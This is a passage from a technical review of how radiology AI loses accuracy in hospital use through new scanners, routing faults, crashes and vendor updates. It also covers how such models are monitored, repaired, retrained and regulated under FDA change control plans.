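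The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* describes a later prospective study, GEMINI, which combined live use of Mia in the same region with simulations and found 11 additional cancers, an increase of 10.4%. A trial of several AI systems on 660,000 women across the UK was then planned to start in autumn 2025.

### Too many flags in London

Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it at 12 screening sites in the winter of 2023–24 without using its results in anyone's care. They had chosen its threshold using older images, mainly from 2016. They wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader. After about two weeks, its recall rate was far above that limit, so they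 raised the threshold.

| Women recalled | AI, first threshold | Human reader, same weeks | AI, second threshold | Human reader, same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The adjustment met the target at the first service but not at the second. The AI ranked the cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the older and the new images.

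Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including new machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective. Their tests on older images provide some evidence that the machines matter, because the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those examined on the Lorad Selenia. These were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. But Mia's preset threshold had also been far too low on the Selenia Dimensions in Aberdeen, so two companies' products had problems on the same newer machine.

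Two weeks were enough to show the excess recalls but not to measure sensitivity. At the first service, the AI's recall rate of 11.3% came from 1,358 women, so its margin of error was less than 2 percentage points. The whole study included only 73 cancers found at screening. If the AI had detected 90% of them, the margin of error for sensitivity would be about 7 points, and it would be much wider if the cancers were divided between two services and two thresholds. Kelly and colleagues say the study should ideally have run for longer than eight weeks to show how performance changes over time.

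### How quickly a jump shows up

A hospital can detect a jump in flags without waiting for diagnoses. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence from one patient to the next. Let $p_t$ be the expected chance that the software flags patient $t$, given the patient's age and sex, and let $y_t$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. To look for a doubling of the odds of a flag, the usual form of the chart calculates

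$$S_t=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{t-1}+y_t\log 2-\log(1+p_t)\bigr)$$

and gives an alarm when $S_t$ passes a limit.

Suppose the expected rate is 10%, so $p_t=0.1$. Each flag adds 0.60 to the total, and each patient without a flag subtracts 0.10. While the software flags 10% of patients, the total tends to fall and stays near zero. If the rate jumps to 30%, roughly as in Aberdeen, the total rises by 0.11 per patient on average. With a limit of 5, the alarm comes after about 45 patients, and false alarms occur once in several thousand patients.

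This is much faster than the test on chest X-rays in Ontario, which needed thousands of images, because the chart tracks a single number that the fault directly affects. But it detects small changes poorly. If the rate rises from 10% to 12%, the total still tends to fall, and the alarm may not sound for a very long time. A hospital that relies on such a chart will therefore mostly discover sudden, large changes, which may be one reason why most published records describe changes of this kind.

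Luis and colleagues simulated live use of their system at two hospital trusts in the British National Health Service (NHS), using stored chest X-rays and two commercial products. At the trust where they could analyse the products' outputs, most findings were stable over 898 X-rays. The charts gave alarms for three findings from one product and one from the other. Some of these alarms may be false, because the researchers ran many charts and did not correct for the number. An alarm could also result from a real increase in disease rather than a fault in the software.

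### Scans that never reached the algorithm

Software can also fail because it doesn't receive images it can process. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, developed itself and has put into use since 2019. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline or measure parts of the body, and the others process images, for example by removing noise.

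When a new scan arrives, routing software reads its header and applies fixed rules to decide which algorithm should receive it. One algorithm, which maps nerve fibres in the brain from MRI scans, stopped running automatically because the clinic had changed the description of the scan series in the header and the routing rule no longer matched. Until the team updated the rule, the algorithm ran only on request.

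An algorithm that outlined the prostate for radiotherapy also stopped running. The scans still had the expected description, but after changes to the clinic's computer systems they no longer reached the algorithm. The team retired the algorithm because the clinic already had another model that could do the job.

A test on archived scans would have missed both failures, because the networks themselves were working as before. The team noticed them from a weekly email listing how often each algorithm had run, and from charts of the same numbers. Before the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results.

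New scanners caused a different kind of failure in an algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain. The algorithm crashed increasingly often during much of 2024, but the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%, which partly hid the rise in the monthly figures. Staff reported individual crashes, but each looked unique until the team examined them together in an annual review. Many of the failed scans came from the clinic's new photon-counting CT scanners.

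The algorithm could, however, process some scans from these machines. It crashed when the slices were thin or had unusually many pixels. A scan with 1,024 by 1,024 pixels per slice, and slices half as thick, contains eight times as much data as an ordinary 512-by-512 scan. The algorithm often ran for more than an hour on the large scans before crashing. Specialists who prepare the outlines for 3D images typically needed only 44 minutes to draw them from scratch, or 19 minutes if the algorithm had supplied a first version.

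The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. This prevented most of the crashes and delays, but the specialists had to outline the excluded scans without the algorithm's help. The team then developed a new model to handle the size and contrast of the new scanners' images.

Crashes and missing results are relatively easy to count, but if an algorithm finishes normally and outlines the wrong area, a person has to notice the mistake. The Mayo Clinic relies on its staff to report such errors. Usage figures can also be misleading. For one algorithm, the number of results that radiologists accepted or rejected rose unexpectedly because a single new user had been clicking on the wrong algorithm's results. Cook and colleagues report run counts, failures and their causes, but not how the accuracy of the 17 algorithms changed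 over the years.

### Crashes in Moscow and an update to the AI itself

*Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*, by Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (August 2026), reports how often the system failed over 25 months in Moscow. They counted an examination as a failure if the software did not process all four standard images. The monthly failure rate exceeded 10% only once, at 11.1%, and the average fell from 3.0% to 0.8% over the study. The researchers think the peaks came from unsuitable settings on mammography machines, breakdowns of the image archive and problems with the company's servers.

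The system's AUC was 0.83 in the first test, fell to 0.78 in the second, and reached 0.92 in the last. The company updated the system six times during the monitoring, so these results don't show how the accuracy of a model changes when it isn't updated. Each result also came from only 100 cases, and four of the researchers work for the developer.

A new version of an AI tool can change results as abruptly as a new scanner. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a tool that finds and measures lung nodules, small spots on CT that may be early cancers. An audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans and found that they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

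The audit doesn't show which version was more accurate. Even if the new version is more accurate, a doctor who compares its measurements with a patient's earlier ones could mistake the change of software for a growing nodule.

### Brain-bleed detectors and screening programmes

According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), hospitals commonly leave radiology AI unmonitored once it is in use. The paper introduces a monitor for commercial software that looks for bleeding in the brain. The monitor uses several models to estimate how far a doctor should trust the software's answer on each scan, without needing access to the software's inner workings. The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans. Such a monitor can warn a doctor about a doubtful result, which is useful even if the software's average accuracy never changes.

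*Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, published in January 2026, examined a commercial detector called RAPID ICH in an unselected group of emergency patients. The detector's positive predictive value was low, meaning that many of its flags were false alarms. The researchers recommend testing such tools locally before installing them, to avoid adding to radiologists' work. The study measured accuracy in a single group of patients, so it can't show whether the detector's accuracy had changed since its release.

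Large screening studies usually have the same limitation. Comparing two groups of women can show whether a programme benefits from AI, but a model could slowly lose accuracy during the study without changing the overall result much. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the share of women recalled was 20% lower with AI in a Danish programme and 13% higher in a Spanish one, in relative terms. It did not clearly change in MASAI, a Swedish trial, or PRAIM, a German study. The review attributes these differences to the choice of threshold and the way each programme settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithms.

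### Product recalls and incident reports

Regulators' databases cover far more products than any hospital's records, but in less detail. In these databases, a "recall" means that a company corrects a faulty product or removes it from use. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices authorised in the United States, half of them within 1.2 years of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices were for radiology, as were most of the authorised devices.

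The figure of 1.2 years does not measure how quickly models typically become outdated. A design fault is present from the first day but may take a year to discover. Many of the devices are also too new to have been recalled after five or ten years.

The stated reasons for the recalls are mostly ordinary software problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75.2% of them to software. In some cases, the software had lost scans or sent them to multiple patients. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* lists software design as the most common root cause, at 42%. Both studies include devices that don't read images. They also cover many of the same recalls, so their counts shouldn't be added together.

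*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in June 2026, examined reported problems with 903 devices. The most common problems among the recalled devices were use that differed from what the manufacturer expected (12 devices), trouble running the software (11) and unexpected output (10). Unexpected output could include both a loss of accuracy after a scanner upgrade and a simple programming error, because the categories don't separate the two.

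Many failures probably never reach these databases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that incident reports are likely to be insufficient, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. The existing reports can still reveal specific dangers. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a 2022 warning from its American counterpart about an AI tool that had missed a brain bleed in a child. Developers train many such tools mainly on adults, and the Royal College advises hospitals to get written confirmation of which patient groups a product is suitable for.

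### Why there are so few records of accuracy over time

Confirming a diagnosis in breast screening can take years, so Kelly and colleagues used the share of women recalled as a substitute for accuracy. This works best when a fault produces too many flags. In Aberdeen, the upgrade would have overwhelmed the clinic with recalls, and staff would have noticed within days. If it had lowered Mia's scores instead, the clinic would have recalled fewer women than usual. Some of the missed cancers might have been found only when women developed symptoms or attended their next screening three years later.

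Hospitals can also record how often doctors disagree with the software, as the Royal College of Radiologists recommends, but this rate may also change because the doctors do. Luis and colleagues asked eight readers to accept or reject the results of two chest X-ray products in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, the odds that a reader accepted a result rose by about 8% with each session, although the companies had not updated the software. Without correct diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it as carefully. If a model became less accurate while its users became more trusting, the rate of disagreement might not change.

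The published reports are unlikely to be a representative sample either. Suppose 200 hospitals use a product and it fails suddenly at 10 of them. If half of those 10 publish a report, but only 1 in 100 of the others do, readers will find about five reports of failure and two of stable service. They might conclude that the product fails at most hospitals, when it failed at 5%. The reports could also understate failure, because a hospital that never checks its software will not discover a gradual decline.

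Luis and colleagues found few reports on monitoring in everyday radiology. Even where monitoring exists, the data may not be kept long enough to reveal a trend. Their own platform kept its raw data for 30 days. That period had passed by the time they extracted the data from the second trust, so they could no longer check whether the images or the software's outputs there had changed.

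## Experiments in repairing and updating models

The Mayo Clinic repaired one algorithm by editing a routing rule, and the company behind Mia responded to Aberdeen's upgrade by changing a threshold. Neither repair altered the network. Retraining takes more work, because it usually requires new labels and someone always has to retest the model. A hospital therefore needs to know what has changed before it chooses a repair.

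| What has changed | Typical sign | Repair | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores from one machine move together | The share of flagged cases jumps, but the AUC holds | Adjust the threshold or realign the scores | Few or none |
| The disease becomes rarer or more common | Scores no longer match real frequencies | Correct the scores for the new prevalence | None, if the prevalence is known |
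| Images look unlike the training images | The AUC or Dice score falls | Retrain with images from the new machine | Usually needed |
| The disease, its treatment or the labelling rules change | Old labels no longer fit current cases | Collect new labels and retrain | Needed |
| Scans miss the software or crash it | Results are missing | Fix the routing or file handling | None |

### Aligning scores by rank

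*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) introduced unsupervised prediction alignment, which corrects a shift in a model's scores without using any diagnoses. If a score of 0.6 is higher than 90% of the scores on a new scanner, the method replaces it with the score that was higher than 90% of those on the original scanner. The old threshold can then stay in place.

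The algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the model on a reference set from the original scanner and an alignment set from the new one. For each set, calculate the share of scores at or below every value $s$, written $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$.
2. Match the two curves with straight-line segments, so that each new score has a reference score of the same rank.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner by

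$$s'=F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{new}}(s)\bigr).$$

The conversion keeps the cases in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged.

The researchers trained an ordinary convolutional network on 12,285 British mammography cases. They used images from a Hologic machine to choose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity, and tested the network on images from three other makes of machine. They fitted the alignment on 1,000 cases, measured the result on 2,500 others, and repeated this 500 times with different samples. The table shows Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

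| New machine | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto (Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens (Britain) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE (Britain) | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index improved only for Giotto, but an unsuitable threshold doesn't always lower the index. A sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70% gives 0.60, and so does 80% for both. On the Siemens and GE machines, the fixed threshold had also upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and alignment largely restored it. This balance matters to a screening programme that can handle only a certain number of recalls. Alignment also improved calibration on a new scanner, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original machine.

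The researchers also simulated changes over time, with 250 cases a week. In one simulation, a new scanner gradually replaced the old one. They refitted the alignment every week, separately for each scanner, using cases from the previous two weeks. Sensitivity and specificity stayed in balance, whereas without alignment they drifted far apart. In another, they suddenly sharpened the images to imitate a software update. The balance changed at once. Alignment soon restored it, but could not take full effect until the third week, because until then the two-week window still contained images from before the update.

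An alignment set of 250 cases was enough to restore the balance on the mammography machines, and 500 cases gave stable, nearly optimal results. Many screening sites examine 500 women within days.

### When prevalence changes as well

Alignment assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly constant. Suppose a perfect model flags exactly the 100 patients in every 1,000 who have a disease. An outbreak then raises the number to 300, while the scanner stays the same. Without alignment, the model would flag all 300. Alignment would bring the share of flagged patients back to 10%, leaving 200 sick patients unflagged. If the number instead fell to 10, alignment would still flag 100 people, 90 of them healthy.

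For this reason, the researchers advise against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that staff can look for other causes. A hospital that knows its new prevalence can also resample the reference set to match it. No version of the method can repair a network that has become worse at ranking cases, because the method doesn't change their order.

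Gao and colleagues avoided the assumption about prevalence by using a larger network as the reference. As described earlier, they added one constant to the raw scores of a small network that recognises dividing cells. They ran both networks on unlabelled images from the new scanner and chose the constant that brought the small network's probabilities closest to the large one's. With five images, containing about 150 cells, the small network's F1 score came within 0.005 of the best possible with a threshold chosen using labels.

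They then resampled the cells so that 20% or 60% were dividing, instead of the original 39%. Their method scored 0.06 to 0.08 higher on F1 than a threshold that flagged the same share of cells as before. The method depends on the large network staying accurate on the new scanner. The constant hardly helped with one of the four large networks, whose own threshold was poor.

Gao and colleagues also compared repairs in order of the effort they require. One repair updates the normalisation statistics, which are averages from the training images that many convolutional networks use to rescale their internal responses. These averages may not suit a new scanner. Recalculating them requires new images but no labels, and does not change the learned parameters.

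| Small network on a new scanner | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No repair | 0.725 |
| One constant added | 0.762 |
| Normalisation statistics updated, then a constant added | 0.777 |
| Retrained with the large network's answers as labels | 0.788 |
| Large network, for comparison | 0.814 |

The two low-effort repairs together achieved about four-fifths of the gain from retraining. All the images showed breast cancer and came from three scanners, so the proportion could be quite different for other tasks.

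### Why retraining can erase old skills

When a developer retrains a network on new images alone, the training error covers only those images, so it doesn't rise if the network gets worse on the old ones. For example, a network might have a single parameter $w$, with an error of $(w-1)^2$ on old images and $(w-3)^2$ on new ones. Training on old images sets $w$ to 1. Further training on new images moves it to 3, and the error on old images rises from 0 to 4. This decline in performance on old data is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on both sets equally would give $w=2$ and an error of 1 on each. A deep network has millions of parameters and can often find values that suit both sets much better than this.

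Forgetting matters when a hospital uses old and new scanners side by side, or when a company sells one model to hospitals with different equipment. It does no harm if the old scanner has been permanently retired.

The simplest protection is to keep all the old images and retrain on everything. If that isn't possible, developers can keep a small selection and mix it into later training, a method called rehearsal or replay. Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*, developed a way to choose the selection when nobody records which scanner each image came from. They tested it on outlining parts of the heart in MRI slices:

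1. Train the network on 1,120 slices from the first scanner make, Siemens.
2. As labelled slices from other makes arrive, add each one to a memory of 128 slices. Once the memory is full, the new slice replaces the stored slice with the most similar visual style.
3. Make a training batch from the new slices that the network outlines poorly, and fill it up with random slices from the memory.
4. Adjust the network's parameters on this batch, then return to step 2.

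To measure style, they used a second network, pretrained on everyday photographs, which produces maps of where various patterns occur in an image. Let $f_i(p)$ be the strength of pattern $i$ at position $p$. For each pair of patterns, they calculated

$$G_{ij}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{p} f_i(p)\,f_j(p),$$

where $N$ is the number of patterns and $M$ the number of positions. The value is large when two patterns tend to occur in the same places. Adding up over positions discards where in the image this happens, so $G$ describes texture and contrast more than anatomy. Two slices have similar styles if their values of $G$ are close.

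Slices from a new scanner therefore mostly replace one another and leave the older styles in the memory. Random replacement would gradually remove those older styles. If 758 slices from one new scanner arrived in a row and each replaced a random slice, any given older slice would have about a 0.3% chance of remaining, or $(127/128)^{758}$.

The table gives the average Dice scores after the network had trained on slices from all four makes in turn, along with two comparisons.

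| Training | Siemens | GE | Philips | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens only, no updates | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 |
| Updates on new slices alone | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| Updates with a random memory | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 |
| Updates with dynamic memory | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| All slices together | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 |

Dynamic memory prevented forgetting, but forgetting was mild even without it. Updating on new slices alone lowered the score on Siemens images by 0.016, and on GE images the updated network scored 0.037 lower than the one without updates. Updating helped a lot on Canon images, which differed most from the others, but only a little on Philips images. On GE images, the network with dynamic memory did no better than the one that had never trained on GE images. Training on all the slices together gave the best result for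 every make, so a developer who can keep the old images has good reason to do so.

Perkonigg and colleagues also tested the method on finding lung nodules in CT slices. Updates improved detection on all four sources of images, but on the last source dynamic memory did worse than a random memory or no memory. Nodules there averaged 6.0 millimetres across, compared with 8.3 in the other images. This was partly a population shift, and a memory organised by image style doesn't respond to nodule size. The test sets were small, with only 18 images from one scanner.

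The method needs a correct label for every arriving image, which hospitals rarely have. It also requires storing patients' images, which may raise privacy concerns. One alternative, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data and stores no images. In the heart experiment, it did only slightly better on the older scanners than updating without any protection.

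### Retraining half of an eye-scan system

A system's design can reduce the number of new labels that an update needs. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected light to make 3D scans of the retina. The first network turns each scan into a map of 15 classes, such as layers of the retina, fluid and image artefacts. The second network receives only this map and recommends how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist.

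The system's first network was trained on 877 partly outlined scans from a Topcon device, and the second on maps of 14,884 scans with known outcomes. On new Topcon scans, the system gave the wrong referral for 55 of 997 patients, or 5.5%. On scans from a Heidelberg Spectralis, the error rate was 46.6%, because the first network misidentified unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of the retina.

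De Fauw and colleagues then outlined tissue in 152 Spectralis scans and retrained the first network on these and the original 877, leaving the second network unchanged. The error rate on the same 116 Spectralis patients fell to 3.4% (four errors). The new device changed how tissue looked but not which tissue patterns required urgent treatment, so the second network remained useful and the update needed no new diagnoses.

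The original system lost less accuracy on scans from a third device, the Zeiss Cirrus. Its error rate was 16.4% on 61 scans, and retraining the first network with six outlined scans reduced it to 9.8%. The number of errors fell from about ten to six, which is too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

The two-stage design made the system easier to update but no more accurate on the original device, where a single network that predicted the referral directly from the scan also had an error rate of 5.5%. The design would help less after a manifestation shift, because a new treatment could change which tissue patterns are dangerous, and the second network would then need new labels too.

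### Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on continual learning, in which a network keeps training as new data arrive, has focused on which old cases to replay. *Stable-Drift* (2025) replays the cases whose internal features change most as the network adapts to a new hospital, on the theory that the network is most likely to forget them. It reports state-of-the-art results on COVID-19 images.

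For outlining, the quality of the stored examples may matter more than their number. *BBR-Net* (Ullah, Choi and Kim, 2026) selects examples that show organ edges clearly and represent each tissue type fairly. In one test setting, the network stayed almost as accurate on the old images as a network trained on old and new images together. Forgetting increased steadily as the structural information in the stored examples became less reliable. Ullah and colleagues conclude that a larger memory alone cannot make up for poor examples. A hospital that stores hastily drawn outlines might therefore see little benefit from replay.

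Other methods address the privacy problem. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), a paper on outlining the heart in ultrasound images, describes a 2023 method called GarDA that generates artificial images in the style of earlier scanners, so nobody has to keep the real ones. According to the paper, the generated images may contain errors, which could then enter the training data. The paper also describes distillation methods, which train the updated network to give answers similar to those of an earlier version.

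### New versions of commercial products

Product updates often combine several changes, and customers may not know what they are. The best evidence of an update's effect comes from running the old and new versions on the same images.

*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) compared two prototypes of Siemens software that detects bleeding in the brain. The researchers ran the newer prototype on 2,960 head CT scans taken in Würzburg, Germany, between 2020 and 2022, but the comparison covers only the 996 scans that the earlier prototype had also processed.

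| | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found (of 103) | 80 | 91 |
| False alarms (of 893 scans without a bleed) | 22 | 44 |
| Sensitivity | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 94.4% |

The newer version found 11 more bleeds but raised twice as many false alarms, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower. Many hospitals would accept the extra false alarms because brain bleeds are so dangerous, but lowering the earlier version's threshold might have achieved much the same result. If the raw scores followed two normal distributions of equal spread, as in the score-shift example above, the AUC would be 0.973 for the earlier version and 0.978 for the newer one. On this assumption, the newer version ranked the scans only a little better, despite having more training cases and more detailed labels.

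The comparison also shows why both versions need to be tested on the same images. The newer version found 96% of the bleeds in the 1,964 scans that only it processed, which raised its sensitivity over all 2,960 scans to 93.6%. Comparing that figure with the earlier version's 77.7% would have made the improvement look about one and a half times its actual size.

Researchers in Britain compared two consecutive versions of the mammography product Lunit Insight MMG using PERFORMS, a national scheme that tests the skill of people who read screening mammograms. Its cases have confirmed diagnoses, so the researchers did not have to wait years for results. On 600 cases, the older version had an AUC of 0.93 and the newer one 0.94, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 87.4% for the older version, 88.2% for the newer one, and an average of 79.0% for more than 1,200 human readers.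 The newer version found 88.7% of the cancers, compared with 83.2% for the human readers ($p=0.04$).

The test is better suited to comparing versions of software than to comparing software with people. Human readers know that such a test contains many cancers, so they may recall more women than they would at work, which would lower their specificity. A fixed set of cases can quickly show whether an update has made a product worse on familiar images, but it can't show a problem with a machine whose images aren't in the set.

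A new version of a model may also improve on some cancers but not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that in Norway, the share of screen-detected cancers given the highest risk score rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one. For cancers found between screenings, which human readers had not picked up at screening, the share was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer. The update therefore improved scores mainly for cancers that human readers were already detecting.

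### An update that made rectum outlines worse

In *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality* (2025), Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues tested three versions of AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, a Siemens product that outlines organs for radiotherapy. They used CT scans of 109 patients at a hospital in Tokyo and checked 28 organs.

To save work, they first compared each version's outlines with the previous version's, which they could do without a doctor. The outlines of only nine organs differed by more than strict limits. For these organs, they compared each version's outlines with the doctors', using several measures including the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, so it shows local errors that a Dice score can miss.

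| Organ | Average Hausdorff distance before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2.94 cm | 1.37 cm |
| Rectum | 0.76 cm | 1.13 cm |
| Bladder (a later update) | 0.70 cm | 0.54 cm |

After the update, the model's brain and bladder outlines moved closer to the doctors', but its rectum outlines got worse ($p=0.041$). The average Dice score for the rectum stayed at 0.85, so a hospital that checked only this score would have missed the decline. In one of the 25 patients who had pelvic scans, the updated model marked a separate area that was clearly not the rectum, and the Hausdorff distance reached 5.68 centimetres. Without this patient, the average Hausdorff distance after the update would have been about 0.94 centimetres. The updated model also drew the rectum too short in nine of the 25 patients.

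Measured accuracy on the brain improved more because the convention changed than because the model recognized the brain better. The old version counted the brainstem as part of the brain, while the new one left it out, as the Tokyo doctors did. At a hospital that includes the brainstem, the same update would have appeared to reduce accuracy.

Tomita and colleagues found no mention of the rectum change in the company's documentation. They did not measure how the change affected radiation doses, and doctors normally check outlines before treatment. Still, a short local test could easily have missed the worst error. If a fault affects one patient in 25, a test on ten patients has a 66% chance of including no affected patients, and the test would need 74 patients to bring that chance below 5%.

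### When a detected shift is harmless

A change in a network's features doesn't affect its scores if the change is perpendicular to the classifier's weights. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested alarms on six such changes in two public chest X-ray networks, where changes of this kind can occur in 1,013 of the 1,024 feature dimensions. An alarm that compared features went off for all six, while one that compared scores never went off.

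They then altered X-rays in ten ways, including blur, noise and rotation, each at three strengths. The feature alarm went off in 97% of the tests and the score alarm in 52%. They measured harm by the increase in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (0 or 1). The size of the change in features predicted this increase no better than a simple guess based on the average harm from other alterations. The change in the average predicted probability predicted it with less than half the error of the simple guess.

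But no signal worked best for every kind of harm. The change in average probability predicted the loss of AUC less accurately than the simple guess did. In 22 of 60 results, the alteration improved one measure of calibration. Badea and colleagues suggest that an alarm based on features justifies checking the equipment and image processing. They reserve human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version for signals linked to a particular kind of harm.

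Both networks were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Two better networks gave the same result in the test with harmless feature changes. But the altered X-rays were artificial, so the alarm rates don't predict how often real changes at a hospital would be harmless.

### New labels and new tests

Labels from routine work may be unsuitable for updating a model, because doctors often produce them with the old model's help. Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 cancers, and doctors who rely on it find only 5 of the other 20. The records then list 15 patients with cancer as healthy. Retraining on these records trains the new model to classify such cancers as normal. Testing the old model on them also gives a sensitivity of 94% (80 of 85), when the true figure is 80%.

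Corrected outlines also tend to stay close to the model's. If doctors remove only half of a 2-millimetre error, a retrained model could match the saved outlines perfectly and still be 1 millimetre out. A hospital can reduce this bias by asking experts to label a random sample of images without seeing the software's output. In Würzburg, radiologists wrote their original reports without the software. However, a second radiologist checked only the scans on which the report and the software disagreed, so a bleed missed by both the first radiologist and the software would have counted as a correct negative.

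Every new version also needs testing, which can take longer than the update itself. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 cancers. At the rate found by screening in Aberdeen, that means about 17,000 examinations, or nearly a year's work for the service, not including the wait for cancers that appear later. A programme that installed a new version every month could not measure any version's sensitivity this precisely on its own current patients. Stored cases, such as those used in PERFORMS, allow a much quicker comparison, but they come from older machines and patients, so they are least informative when the update is for a new scanner.

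## Rules and surveys on changing models in use

In the United States and Europe, software that diagnoses disease from medical images is a medical device. For certain changes to its model, a company needs outside approval before it can sell the new version, even after retraining and testing it.

### Why most models stay locked

American companies bring most imaging software to market through a procedure called 510(k), in which they show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of FDA's advice to companies, a company must generally make a new submission if it later changes the device in a way that affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes without a submission if it documents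 them. Retraining can alter the score of every image, so it may well count as a significant change, and the simplest way for a company to avoid another submission is not to retrain the model.

Companies do seek FDA clearance for new versions of their software, but often years after the previous clearance. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026) lists several examples. In July 2023, FDA cleared UltraSight's software, which guides people taking ultrasound images of the heart. The company obtained a further clearance in December 2025, covering handheld, laptop and cart-based machines. Koios Medical obtained clearances for its breast-ultrasound software in 2019 and 2024. These intervals include the time the companies spent developing the new versions, so they don't measure how long FDA's review took.

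Whether a company must make a new submission depends on what it does to its device. If a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients get older, the model may become less accurate, but no new submission is due because the model itself has not changed. A company that retrains the model to restore its accuracy may need to make one.

### Changes approved in advance

A law passed in December 2022 gave American companies another option, the predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a company with such a plan can make certain planned changes without a new submission. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Plans are optional, and a company that wants to add one to a product already on sale will probably need a new submission, according to FDA's webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025).

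The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts. The table applies them to an imaginary company that wants its mammography model, which works on maker A's machines, to work on maker B's too.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
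|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often updates will come, and whether every hospital gets the same one | Accept images from maker B's machine; one version for all hospitals, at most once a year |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Collect mammograms from maker B's machines at several hospitals, retrain, and test on both makes |
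| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how testing will control the risks | More clinics can use the model, but it may get worse on maker A's images |

FDA considers three types of change generally suitable. A company may improve a model's performance by retraining it on new data of the same kind. It may add new sources of images, including different makes, models or versions of a scanner. It may also adapt the model to a particular group within the patient population FDA authorised it for. The intended use must stay the same, and FDA recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the company can test.

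The test cases must stay hidden from the model's developers and should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The company compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original reveals gradual decline. If each version could pass despite losing 1 percentage point of sensitivity compared with the one before, five updates could lose 5 points in total.

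Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) counted more than 1,250 authorised AI-enabled devices on FDA's list in July 2025, for imaging and other uses, up from 950 in August 2024. This total does not show how many of the devices have a change control plan. Even a count of plans would not show how many companies had used theirs, or whether the updated models were more accurate.

### Adding a scanner, step by step

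Suppose the imaginary company's model finds 90% of cancers on maker A's images. For maker B's images, the company commits to a pass mark: the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be above 85%. It sets a similar mark for specificity and requires the new version to pass on maker A's images too.

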